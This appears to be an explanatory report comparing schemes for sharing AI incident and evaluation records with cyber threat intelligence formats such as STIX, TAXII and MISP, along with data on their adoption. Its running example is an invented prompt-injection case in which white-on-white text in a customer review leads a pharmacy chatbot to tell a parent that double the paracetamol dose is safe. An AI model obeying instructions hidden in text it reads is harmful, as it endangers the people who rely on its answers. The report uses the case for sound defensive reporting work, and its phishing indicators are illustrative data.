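# Shared data formats for AI evaluation results and incident reports, and what cyber threat intelligence teaches about them

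## What AI organisations exchange and what a shared format settles

Organisations that build, test, buy or regulate AI systems hold test results and incident reports that others could use. A hospital about to install a chatbot would like to know how the same model behaved in a pharmacy, but at present it has little chance of finding out. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 forms and proposed schemes for reporting AI failures and found that they collect different information and sort it under different headings. It also found little evidence that developers pass the reports they receive to competitors whose models may fail in the same way.

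Computer security faced this problem earlier. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, dates the modern exchange of information about attacks and weaknesses to around 1990. Security teams have since built shared formats for this information, including STIX and MISP. A shared format consists of a schema, which defines the fields a record may or must contain and the values each may take, and an agreed way of writing records as files that other organisations' software can read.

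### Six records of one failure

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, using a language model rented from a developer. The chatbot reads customer reviews to answer questions about products. Someone posts a review of a children's paracetamol syrup and adds an instruction in white text on a white background, so shoppers cannot see it. The instruction is for any AI that reads the review to say that double the packet dose is safe. The chatbot gives a mother this advice. She follows it, and her son spends a night in hospital. The next day a father gets the same answer, but he mentions it at the counter and the pharmacist stops him.

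| Record | What it holds | In the pharmacy's case |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system leads to harm | The boy's night in hospital |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm and did not | The father's escape at the counter |
| Flaw | A reproducible undesired behaviour or weakness of an AI system, whether or not it has caused harm | The chatbot obeys instructions hidden in text that it reads |
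| Software vulnerability | A weakness in a particular piece of software that an attacker can exploit | Version 2.3 of the review plug-in passes invisible text to the model; version 2.4 removes it |
| Indicator | A pattern that reveals a known attack when it turns up again | The planted sentence and the account that posted it |
| Evaluation result | The outcome of a defined test, with the settings needed to interpret it | A dangerous dose in 62 of 200 test questions, with the model version and settings |

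Each record suits a different reader. A health regulator wants the incident record, while the model's developer and the other customers who rent the model want the flaw record. Another online shop can use the indicator immediately by searching its own reviews for the planted sentence, though it loses most of its value once the attacker rewords that sentence.

The customs for disclosing vulnerabilities are the most settled. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), whoever finds a vulnerability tells the vendor first and allows time for a repair before going public. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system, which the American non-profit MITRE manages, then provides a standard way to catalogue it.

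Not all practitioners use the table's distinctions. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they note is that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. Their form avoids the problem with two yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, and could someone with bad intent use it? The answers determine whether a report is classified as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.

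McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, describes how the founders of the AI Incident Database, a public collection that began as a spreadsheet in 2018, chose the word "incident" over several alternatives. "Accident" and "malfunction" excluded intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" did not refer to events, and "crash" and "recall" were too narrow.

The word also leaves unclear how many incidents to count. If forty parents had read the same bad advice, that could be one incident or forty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved question, both when one failure recurs and when one model harms many people.

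### The same report, twice

The pharmacy might write to its peers like this:

> On the evening of 3 March a mother in Leeds asked our website assistant how much children's paracetamol she could give her four-year-old son, who had a fever. It told her that double the dose on the packet was safe. She gave it once, felt uneasy and rang the night line. The hospital kept him until morning and he is well. We think a doctored customer review caused the wrong answer, though our supplier doubts that. We have switched the reviews off. Please keep this among the member pharmacies.

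Or it might send this:

```json
{
  "id": "PHARM-2026-0017",
  "record_type": "incident",
  "date": "2026-03-03",
  "country": "GB",
  "system": { "name": "CounterChat", "version": "4.1" },
  "harm_type": "physical",
  "people_harmed": 1,
  "cause": "hidden_instruction",
  "actions_taken": ["reviews_disabled"],
  "sharing": "members_only"
}
```

The second version is in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a convention for writing data as plain text. Each field has a name, then a colon, then a value. Quotation marks go around words but not numbers. Curly braces enclose a group of fields, such as the system's name and version. Square brackets enclose a list, so the pharmacy could add a second action after the first.

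A program can take a record in this form and immediately reject it if it has no date, add up the people harmed across a thousand such records, or pull out every case that involves version 4.1. It can also use rules to decide where to send a record. When a report names a model, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built adds the model's developer and the relevant coordinators and databases to the suggested distribution list.

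The record also includes a version number, which the letter omits and whoever fills in the fields has to find. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location, but most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

Some of the lost details are trivial, but the doubt about the cause matters. "We think" and the supplier's disagreement have been reduced to `hidden_instruction`, which a later analyst will count as an established case. The record also omits the mother's unease after one dose, which probably explains why the boy was not more seriously harmed.

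More fields can preserve some of what is lost. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification of AI failures, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, that also marks each label as "known" or "potential". But every extra field gives busy people more to fill in, and Longpre and colleagues found that reporters asked for short forms while recipients asked for thorough ones. An easier remedy is to keep the whole letter in the record as one long text field, as their tool does with its description field, but then everyone who receives the record also receives the mention of Leeds and the boy's age.

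A record can follow a shared format correctly and still contain a disputable judgement. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report about researchers who extracted part of a commercial model's internal parameters through its public interface. The field for real-world harm is set to "true", and the field for how the problem came to light is set to "testing". Some readers would call this a successful experiment rather than an incident, but a program that filters on the harm field will not detect that disagreement.

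### What else sender and recipient must agree on

The pharmacy's record would still be of little use to another organisation's computer, because the sender and recipient have to agree on seven things, of which the schema is only one.

Identifiers are names that everybody uses to refer to one event or one product. The difficulty of working without them is clear in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which set out to compare AI incidents with companies' stock-market filings. It drew on three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

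To find entries that described the same event, they first joined records that cited the same news article or AI Incident Database number. They then grouped records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other, and had a language model decide which of these belonged together. They instructed the model to keep records apart when in doubt, because a false match deletes an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This produced 9,001 incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 9,705 entries from the same three collections, in which an event recorded in all three could appear three times. With common identifiers, most of this matching would be a routine database operation.

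A vocabulary lists the permitted terms and their meanings. Two databases can both have a "deployer" field but use different definitions of the term. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU's AI Act, under which a deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. They found that the AI Incident Database lists hackers who exploited an AI system at Meta as deployers alongside the company. Software that merged the two fields would raise no error but would produce a wrong table of who was responsible.

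Without a common schema, reports may omit information the recipient needs. The forms in the survey by Longpre and colleagues have between 7 and 53 fields. Recipients said that knowing whether the reporter had already gone public, or was about to, was critical for deciding what to handle first, but only two of the forms include that question.

File encoding is the layer that tolerates errors least. A program that reads JSON, one such encoding, stops at the first misplaced character. The JSON schema printed in ETSI's specification lacks a comma and a closing brace, so a standard JSON reader could not parse it.

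A transport protocol sets the rules for how one computer requests and receives records from another. Without one, people send reports as attachments. That works for ten reports a month, but recipients can't query an inbox for every new report since Monday about version 4.1 of a system.

The last two layers govern permission. A handling marking is a label that specifies who may see a record and what they may do with it. In the pharmacy's file, it is the line `members_only`. If the line is missing, the recipient has to guess, and a cautious recipient would withhold a record that a careless one would share. In ETSI's specification for a directory of AI incident resources, a blank access field means that the resource is public.

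The marking is binding only because of the legal agreement. The law also restricts some sharing whatever the label. For example, if a report concerns AI-generated sexual images of children, possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The tool by Longpre and colleagues therefore starts with a question about such material, blocks the ordinary submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

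### Two definitions of an AI incident

Vocabulary looks like the easy layer, a matter of sitting down and agreeing on words. The OECD's experts sat down for more than 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, the organisation's account of the work. The outcome, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out, turns on whether harm happened. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The definition lists four groups of harm:

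- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If the events "could plausibly lead to" such harm, they are an AI hazard, and Perset and Aranda place near misses there.

The OECD then asked the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies for technical standards, to turn its reporting framework into a standard. The committee agreed, and the standard is meant to stay compatible with the OECD's framework, but the current draft defines "AI incident" differently. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by Garris, who edits the draft, gives the definition as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm", with a note that this includes near misses. The wording may still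 change, because the text is a working draft with three more draft stages to pass and a target date of October 2027.

The two definitions classify the case of the father at the pharmacy counter differently, because he received dangerous advice but nobody came to harm. The pharmacy had one incident and one hazard that week under the OECD's definition, but two incidents under the ISO/IEC draft. Neither count is mistaken, but adding figures from a country that uses one definition to figures from a country that uses the other gives a meaningless total.

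Translating between the OECD and ISO/IEC definitions is harder than relabelling. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists "hazard" as a value of the severity field on the OECD's reporting form, so the near miss can be recorded there and a program can find it. A record that follows the ISO/IEC definition can be sorted into the OECD's categories only if some field states whether harm occurred. The OECD's hazards also don't correspond exactly to the ISO/IEC draft's harmless incidents. The plug-in was already passing invisible text to the model before anyone planted a sentence. That circumstance could plausibly lead to harm, so it is an OECD hazard, but it is hard to call it an event because nothing had happened yet.

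Other definitions also differ on whether harm must have occurred. Sidhu and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act, like the OECD, limits its "serious incident" to harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database includes a "near harm" and the AIAAIC Repository includes events that potentially cause harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, therefore warn anyone counting incidents to check first how each database is built.

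There is a good case for recording near misses, whatever they are called. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites two older fields that do so. International aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II rules for banks treat them as data for managing risk. People can learn nearly the same lesson from the pharmacist's catch at the counter as from the boy's night in hospital, with far less harm. It is probably best to record both near misses and harmful incidents, with a separate field for whether harm occurred, so that those who want to count only harm can do so.

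### What may not carry over

Two of the pharmacy's six records look much like things that security teams already exchange. One is the planted sentence, which is short and exact, and which an outsider can use without knowing anything about the boy. The other is the plug-in's weakness, which has an owner, a version number and a fix.

The other four records are more awkward. A readiness to obey hidden text may affect many developers' models at once, and no single vendor can fix it for everyone. The figure of 62 in 200 is close to meaningless without the test's settings. The incident report and the near miss both begin in a private conversation about a child's health. A lesson from cybersecurity may not carry over to records like these if it depends on exact patterns, numbered versions and available patches, which AI data often lack.

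## How cyber threat intelligence is written down and sent

The pharmacy chain also has ordinary security problems. One Tuesday in April, 14 branch managers receive an email from `rota@staff-rota.example` with an attachment that looks like next month's rota but is a program that records keystrokes. One manager opens it, and by evening the attacker has her password. The chain wants to warn other pharmacies before the same email reaches them.

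Security teams use several established tools to record and share threat intelligence. IODEF and STIX are data formats, TAXII is a transport protocol, and MISP is an open-source sharing platform with its own data format. IODEF organizes data around an incident report, STIX splits information into small linked objects, and MISP's format groups searchable values into an event.

### IODEF

*The Incident Object Description Exchange Format Version 2* (Danyliw, 2016) specifies IODEF for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. The format resembles a long official form. It is meant for incident response teams to exchange indicators, reports of attacks, and notes on what they have done or could do in response.

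An IODEF document uses XML, an older format than JSON that encloses each value between named tags. Each incident in the document has set places for different kinds of information. The pharmacy would put the manager's call to the help desk under "Discovery" and the phishing email under "Method". "Assessment" has separate elements for the effect on systems, the effect on the business, the effect measured in time, the effect measured in money, and the sender's confidence. "EventData" covers the computers involved, and one EventData element can contain others, so the sender can break a long attack into stages. Under "Expectation", the pharmacy could ask recipients to block the address the phishing email came from.

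A valid IODEF report needs little more than an identifier, a time and a contact. Danyliw explains that much of what teams exchange has no agreed structure, so the format tries to balance fields that a program can process against free text. As a result, two teams can send valid reports that have few fields in common. *Incident Object Description Exchange Format Usage Guidance* (Kampanakis and Suzuki, 2017) advises on how to handle the format's many options.

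The first version of the Incident Object Description Exchange Format (IODEF) dealt mainly with incident reports, and version 2 added indicators, threat actors and campaigns. Takahashi, Danyliw and Suzuki (2020) later gave IODEF a JSON form in *JSON Binding of the Incident Object Description Exchange Format*. By design, IODEF does not address the legal, cultural and trust-related barriers to sharing.

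### STIX

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) grew out of specifications that the US Department of Homeland Security contributed to OASIS, a consortium that develops technical standards. OASIS (2021) made version 2.1 a standard in June 2021, and *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (OASIS, 2025) corrects the text.

STIX represents a threat as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Some points, called "cyber-observable objects", represent plain facts such as a file, an email address or a network connection, and come in 18 types. Others, called "domain objects", represent analysts' concepts such as malware, an attack method or a threat actor, and come in 19 types. The lines are called relationship objects.

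The pharmacy's warning might look like this. For readability, the identifiers and file hash are shorter than real ones, and the listing omits the specification version, creation time and modification time that each inner object needs.

```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "id": "bundle--1",
  "objects": [
    { "type": "identity", "id": "identity--1",
      "name": "Example Pharmacies" },
    { "type": "indicator", "id": "indicator--1",
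      "created_by_ref": "identity--1",
      "pattern": "[email-addr:value = 'rota@staff-rota.example'] OR [file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '9f2c41']",
      "pattern_type": "stix",
      "valid_from": "2026-04-14T08:00:00Z" },
    { "type": "malware", "id": "malware--1",
      "name": "may-rota.exe", "is_family": false,
      "malware_types": ["keylogger"] },
    { "type": "attack-pattern", "id": "attack-pattern--1",
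      "name": "Spear phishing" },
    { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--1",
      "relationship_type": "indicates",
      "source_ref": "indicator--1", "target_ref": "malware--1" },
    { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--2",
      "relationship_type": "delivers",
      "source_ref": "attack-pattern--1", "target_ref": "malware--1" },
    { "type": "sighting", "id": "sighting--1",
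      "count": 14,
      "sighting_of_ref": "indicator--1",
      "where_sighted_refs": ["identity--1"] }
  ]
}
```

The identity object names the pharmacy chain, and the indicator includes a reference to that object as its creator. A sender who wanted to stay anonymous could omit the reference.

The indicator's pattern is the part that another pharmacy's software can use immediately. Each pair of square brackets encloses something to look for, with the kind of object and the property before the equals sign and the value after it. "OR" means either match is enough. The second value is a hash, a fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single character produces an unrelated one. The sender could also set an end date for the indicator, or write the pattern in another detection language, such as YARA or Snort.

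The malware object describes the attached program. Its "is_family" field is false because the object refers to one program, not a group of related ones. The attack pattern is the method, spear phishing. It stays the same if the attacker changes the email address and the file, so it remains useful for longer, but no filter can block spear phishing as such.

One relationship records that the indicator indicates the malware, and the other records that spear phishing delivers it. Because relationships are separate objects, another organisation can add more later without changing the pharmacy's objects.

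The sighting object records that the indicator turned up 14 times at the pharmacy chain. Only the reference to the thing sighted is required, so a cautious organisation can report a sighting without revealing where it happened or exactly what it saw. The count does not show whether the address or the file matched, and the pharmacy chain would have to attach an "observed data" object to show that. A count of zero is also allowed and means the indicator did not appear.

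A bundle is a container, and OASIS specifies that objects are not related merely because they share one. A sender who wants to present them as parts of one account has to add a grouping or report object.

#### Identifiers and changes

A real STIX identifier consists of the object's type, two hyphens and a 32-digit hexadecimal number. For observables, OASIS recommends computing the number from the object's contents. Two pharmacies that record the same email address then get the same identifier, and software can merge the two records without comparing their contents. For domain objects, OASIS recommends a random number, so two organisations that describe the same campaign get different identifiers, and somebody has to connect the two objects with a "duplicate-of" relationship.

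STIX identifiers can therefore be used to tell whether two files contain the same record, but not whether separate records describe the same event. Allmendinger and colleagues matched AI incidents across three databases by wording and date. They would still have had to do much of that work if all three databases had used STIX.

Only an object's creator may publish a new version of it or revoke it. Anyone else who wants to correct it must create a new object, preferably with a "derived-from" link to the old one. This prevents two organisations from issuing competing versions under one identifier, but a recipient may end up with both the original and someone else's correction.

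#### Extensions

An organisation that needs something STIX lacks can define a new type of object or add properties to an existing type, either in a nested group or at the top level. It describes the addition in an "extension definition" with a version number and a schema, and each record that uses the extension refers to that definition.

Top-level additions are the riskiest because two organisations may choose the same property name for different things, and STIX has no rule for resolving the clash. A recipient that does not understand an extension may ignore it or refuse the content.

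OASIS's draft *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) describes a public repository for extensions and a way for the STIX committee to adopt them into the standard. It also allows private extensions. Under the policy, validation software accepts an extension by default when it cannot find the extension's schema, so a file can pass validation without any check on the fields that matter most to its sender.

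### TAXII

People can email a STIX bundle as an attachment, but TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) lets a program fetch it over an encrypted web connection. In OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), a server holds its data in collections, which are sets of records that a producer hosts and others request. An "API root" groups several collections, such as all those belonging to one trust group.

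A new client first requests the server's list of API roots. ThreatConnect's *Retrieving Data from the TAXII 2.1 Server*, documentation for a commercial product, gives `/taxii2/` as the address for this request. The client then requests the list of collections. From any collection, it can request the objects or a manifest that lists them without their contents. OASIS's *TAXII 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* also covers requests to add or delete an object and to retrieve its versions.

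A pharmacy that wanted every indicator added since Monday might send this:

```text
GET /pharmacies/collections/phishing/objects/?added_after=2026-04-13T00:00:00Z&match[type]=indicator
```

A TAXII client can filter objects by arrival time, type, identifier and version, but "version" here means the version of the STIX record. If a client wanted every report added since Monday about version 4.1 of a chatbot, the server could filter by date, but the client would have to search the results for 4.1 itself.

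OASIS also planned "channels", which would let a producer push data to many recipients at once, but TAXII 2.1 only reserves keywords for them and does not define how they work. Recipients therefore have to keep checking the server for new data. TAXII can carry data in formats other than STIX, so AI organisations would not need a new transport protocol just because they chose a different schema.

### MISP

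MISP combines a data format with a database and a web interface. Its basic unit is the event, a container for everything that an organisation wants to share about one case. The facts inside are attributes, each with a type and a value. This is the phishing attack again, without the identifiers, timestamps and sharing settings of a real event:

```json
{
  "Event": {
    "info": "Fake staff rota sent to branch managers",
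    "date": "2026-04-14",
    "Orgc": { "name": "Example Pharmacies" },
    "Tag": [ { "name": "phishing" } ],
    "Attribute": [
      { "category": "Payload delivery", "type": "email-src",
        "value": "rota@staff-rota.example", "to_ids": true }
    ],
    "Object": [
      { "name": "file", "comment": "Keylogger",
        "Attribute": [
          { "object_relation": "filename", "type": "filename",
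            "value": "may-rota.exe", "to_ids": false },
          { "object_relation": "sha256", "type": "sha256",
            "value": "9f2c41", "to_ids": true }
        ] }
    ]
  }
}
```

"Orgc" is the organisation that created the event. The "to_ids" field marks whether a value is suitable for automatic detection. The pharmacy set it to true for the sender's address and the hash, but false for the file name, because a harmless rota could have the same name.

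A MISP object groups attributes that belong together, in this case the name and hash of one file. Each kind of object follows a template, and users can write new templates without changing the core format. A user would record the 14 deliveries as sightings attached to the sender's address. Users can also record a false positive the same way, to warn others that a value has matched something harmless.

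MISP servers synchronise with one another. When the pharmacy publishes its event, its server can push a copy to connected servers, or those servers can pull it. Each event keeps its identifier when copied, so a receiving server can match a newer version to the one it already holds. The event's distribution setting determines how widely it is shared. An organisation that spots an error in another's event can propose a correction to the owner.

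The MISP version of the warning is shorter and quicker to enter than the STIX version, and it needs no linking objects to show that its contents belong to the same case. If another pharmacy enters the same address in its own event, MISP automatically shows that the two events share a value. STIX is better for recording how facts are connected, for example that an indicator is a sign of certain malware, which a particular group probably uses, with a stated level of confidence. MISP can express such links through references between objects and tags from shared vocabularies, but a sender can easily leave them out, as the pharmacy did. Its event lists a keylogger and includes the word "phishing", so the reader has to infer that the phishing delivered the keylogger.

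### The incident object that STIX left almost empty

The STIX bundle has no object for the manager's stolen password. STIX 2.1 does include an incident object, but OASIS describes it as a stub. It has only a name and an optional description besides the properties that all domain objects share.

The first generation of STIX described incidents in much more detail. MITRE's schema for it has fields for the victim, impact, discovery method, history and status. During the drafting of version 2.1, however, "incident" was only a reserved name. In May 2020, an organisation that received and shared incident reports as one of its main tasks asked on the committee's mailing list which version would define the object (*Questions about the Incident object in STIX 2.1*).

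The editors proposed the stub that November because users had been inventing their own incident objects, and a stub would at least give them one place to attach their extensions. Mates replied in *Adding an Incident SDO stub to 2.1* that an incident object was welcome, but that a stub might do more harm than good if everyone filled it in differently. Mates expected consensus to be difficult and attached a draft design to show how much ideas already differed. The stub allowed OASIS to publish version 2.1 without first settling what an incident record should contain.

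OASIS's *Incident Extension Suite* (2024), a draft, supplies much of what was missing. Its first version put everything inside the incident object, which proved too limited for complex cases. The second version makes events, impacts and tasks separate objects that the incident refers to:

- An event is an activity that causes harm or that somebody investigates because it might. It need not involve an attacker, so an administrator's mistake counts, and some events turn out to be harmless.
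- An impact is a result for the victim. It has one of seven categories: availability, confidentiality, integrity, money, physical damage, damage to others, and traceability, which concerns audit records. A later impact can replace an earlier one as the damage grows or shrinks.
- A task is a piece of work in response, such as resetting the manager's password. A task can block an event, or cause one by mistake.

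The incident record gains fields for the investigation's status, the incident's criticality from 0 to 100, and a "determination", which should stay at "suspected" until the evidence supports a firmer one. It can also include the number of people or systems affected. If that number is missing, the recipient should assume the sender is not sharing it, while zero means none were affected.

These rules suit the pharmacy's chatbot incident well. "Suspected" would have preserved the doubt about whether the doctored review caused the wrong answer. Because the father escaped harm at the counter, the incident could have the determination "blocked", which the draft lists as a possible value when a tool stops a series of phishing emails. Recording separately that zero people were affected would make the incident easy to find as a near miss.

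The categories of impact fit less well. They reflect the interests of an organisation under attack, so the boy's night in hospital would have to go under something like "damage to others". None is named for human rights violations, one of the four groups of harm in the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

The suite is also still rough. The draft calls the property that links one event to the next `next_events_refs`, but its example uses `next_event_refs`, so a program looking for the first name would miss the second. The corrected STIX text of April 2025 still contains the stub.

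### How well AI records fit

An AI flaw most resembles a STIX vulnerability. The weakness in the pharmacy's review plug-in fits easily, since it could have a CVE number and a "course of action" object could recommend version 2.4 as the remedy. The chatbot's tendency to follow hidden text is harder to classify. OASIS defines a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Whoever planted the hidden text arguably did that. But if the chatbot had recommended a double dose to an ordinary customer without any planted text, nobody would have exploited anything, and the double dose would have harmed a child rather than the system.

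The vulnerability object also contains little more than a name, a description and references to outside catalogues. This is enough for software flaws because the CVE catalogue has the details. A flaw in an AI model would need an equivalent catalogue, or far more fields in the object to record the model's version and the instructions it was running under.

#### Reproduced findings and sightings

If a second laboratory reproduces the pharmacy's finding, it could report a sighting of the flaw. The rules for sightings don't require it to publish its transcripts or name itself, and they allow a laboratory to report a count of zero if the chatbot behaves correctly.

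A sighting has no field for the number of attempts. This matters because a language model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, whereas a keylogger is either on a computer or not. A sighting could record the pharmacy's 62 dangerous answers but not the total of 200 questions. It would also record no failures in five attempts the same way as no failures in 5,000, although the second result is much stronger evidence that a repair worked.

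#### Harmful prompts and indicators

The planted sentence looks like a natural indicator. STIX patterns can use wildcards and similar devices, so they don't have to match a sentence exactly. But none of the 18 observable types is a prompt or a model's answer, so the pharmacy would have to treat the text as part of a file or define an extension.

Rewording is a harder problem. Attackers change their files too, and a file hash matches only an exact copy. Security teams have partial solutions, such as end dates for indicators and the "fuzzy" hashes that IODEF supports, which can match nearly identical files. But a hidden instruction has endless paraphrases, which may share no words with each other. It can be translated into Welsh or rewritten in rhyme and still have the same effect on the model.

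A recipient could use another language model to look for text with the same meaning, but then it would be useful to share the detector and its error rate, rather than one bad sentence. The attack-pattern object probably applies better to AI, because "instructions hidden in text that the model reads" describes every paraphrase of the attack. As with spear phishing, though, a person has to turn that description into a defence.

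#### Evaluation results

The closest match in STIX to an evaluation result is the "malware analysis" object, which records what happened when a tool examined a suspicious file. It has fields for the tool and its version, the configuration, the operating system, other installed software, and the start and end times. OASIS says the configuration field lets others set up further runs in the same way. A record of an AI evaluation needs the same kind of information, though the settings differ.

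The similarity ends with the result field, which holds a verdict. The suggested terms in STIX are "malicious", "suspicious", "benign" and "unknown", whereas the pharmacy's result is a rate under stated conditions. Senders may go beyond the suggested terms, so a sender could enter `62-of-200`, but recipients may ignore such values, and a program could not compare them reliably. The object has no field for a numerical score, number of trials or margin of error.

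It also has no good way to identify what the pharmacy tested. The field for the sample accepts a file, network traffic or an "artifact" (a piece of raw data), but the pharmacy rents its model over the internet, so it has no copy to reference. STIX has a software object that could hold the model's name and version, but the sample field does not accept it.

The draft incident extensions include a list of numerical scores, each with a name, a value and a description. But those scores describe an incident and have no fields for test settings, so an evaluation result would need a new type of object. STIX's extension mechanism allows this, but two laboratories could each define their own type, and recipients would be free to ignore both.

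## Why some threat intelligence formats were adopted and others were not

Cybersecurity has produced many carefully designed formats that few people used and a handful that became routine. To explain why, it helps to first separate four meanings of "adopted".

Suppose the pharmacy chain writes its warning about the fake rota in STIX. Its security software must be able to handle STIX files (support), and the chain must send the warning (publication). Another chain's server must then download it (consumption), and a person or a filter there must block `rota@staff-rota.example` (action). Only action protects anyone, but support is the easiest to count, so claims that a format is widely adopted often rest on support alone.

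### STIX is easier to read than to write

MITRE introduced STIX in 2012. A year later CERT Australia, the country's national response team, chose it as the basis for sharing threat intelligence with Australian companies. Jason Smith, the team's technical director, explained the choice in APNIC's *Cyber threat intelligence sharing* (2016). STIX could describe the background to an attack as well as list indicators, and programmers were maintaining Python code for it. Other governments and the financial sector's sharing centre were already using it, which reassured the team that it would last.

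Security vendors then began to support STIX. In 2015 Splunk, which sells software for searching computer logs, announced that its security product could read STIX documents and collect them from TAXII servers, but the announcement did not cover writing them. CERT Australia had expected the market to supply tools for reading and writing STIX, but few products could write it in the detail CERT Australia needed, so it built and maintained its own. Smith thought this made sense for a national team with many recipients, but not for everyone.

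The first version of STIX was also hard to write consistently. It used XML with nested objects and allowed several structures for the same threat (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*). CERT Australia spent much of its effort choosing one way to describe each common case.

STIX moved to OASIS in 2015, and STIX 2 followed in 2017. The new version used JSON and put objects side by side instead of nesting them. Programmers found it easier to work with, but a TAXII server could not share both versions, so organisations had to run two systems or persuade their partners to switch.

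The switch from STIX 1 to STIX 2 took years. About 70% of the STIX objects that Jin and colleagues collected up to April 2023 were in STIX 1. That figure covers more than eight years, so it overstates how much people were still using STIX 1 at the end of that period. The volume of STIX 2 data was rising by then, and Hail a TAXII, the largest source of STIX 1 data, had stopped publishing in June 2022.

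STIX 2 defines how to structure threat data but still leaves senders with many choices about what to write. Beverly's *Building resilience through collaboration* presents a style guide for STIX 2.1 that the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange threat data, developed from 18 months of shared intelligence.

### What people publish in STIX

Jin and colleagues tried to measure public sharing directly. They found 84 services connected with STIX and collected data from ten of them, covering October 2014 to April 2023. Of the rest, 23 were inaccessible and 19 were closed or charged for access. The remaining 32 supported the format, and perhaps consumed data in it, but did not offer their own data through a server or repository.

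The ten sources yielded 10.4 million objects, or 6.4 million without duplicates, an average of 2,063 unique objects a day. Jin and colleagues compare this with the 450,000 new malware samples and unwanted programs that the AV-TEST Institute, which tests security software, records daily. The comparison is a little unfair, because closed groups probably hold much of the better data and one STIX object can describe a whole family of malware. Even so, public STIX feeds clearly cover only a small part of all threats.

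STIX can describe attackers, their campaigns and the links between them, but publishers mostly used it to send lists of malware signatures and web addresses, which made up more than 90% of the data. Only 0.09% of indicators included a rule that detection software could run, and more than half held their information as prose, which somebody would have to read to extract the details. Among the entries for threat actors, 19% contained incorrect information.

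The sources overlapped very little. About 38% of the objects from a typical source repeated data it had already published, but only 4% duplicated another source's data. Jin and colleagues note that earlier studies of threat feeds also found mostly unique data. A recipient therefore gains from subscribing to several feeds, but the low overlap also suggests that each feed covers only a small part of the threat and all the feeds together may still miss a lot.

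Timeliness depended on the type of data. About 72% of web addresses appeared in STIX no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a service for scanning suspicious files and links. Malware hashes were shared much more slowly. Two sources published the first known sample of Mirai, a program that hijacks internet-connected devices, 43 and 55 days after its detection. For the WannaCry ransomware, they took 96 and 109 days. Later variants of both were shared sooner, after 10 to 50 days on average.

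These are only two attacks, but both were famous, so one might expect better sharing. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that 54% of malware samples are active for just 24 hours. A hash that arrives six weeks late may still help an investigator work out what happened, but it will rarely stop an attack.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a large, free STIX exchange, in 2016. Companies join voluntarily under a law that gives them liability protection, which currently runs until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

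The department's inspector general, DHS OIG, reviews the programme every two years. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), except for the 2016 indicator count, which is from its *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
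|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | nearly 0.2 million |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In the early years, almost all participants only received data. The 2020 DHS OIG audit found that 2 of 188 participants contributed indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The auditors considered this shortage of contributors the main obstacle to better information.

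The totals therefore depend on a few large contributors. In 2022, a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them. In March 2024, a private cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on data from its customers. According to the 2025 audit by DHS OIG, this company supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal collection in 2024. Without it, that year's total would have been about 1.5 million.

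Even 10.3 million is probably too high a count of distinct indicators. It is the sum of the public and federal collections, and the platform put more than 4 million indicators into each. If those were largely the same, the number of distinct indicators is closer to 5 million.

#### Whether anyone acted on it

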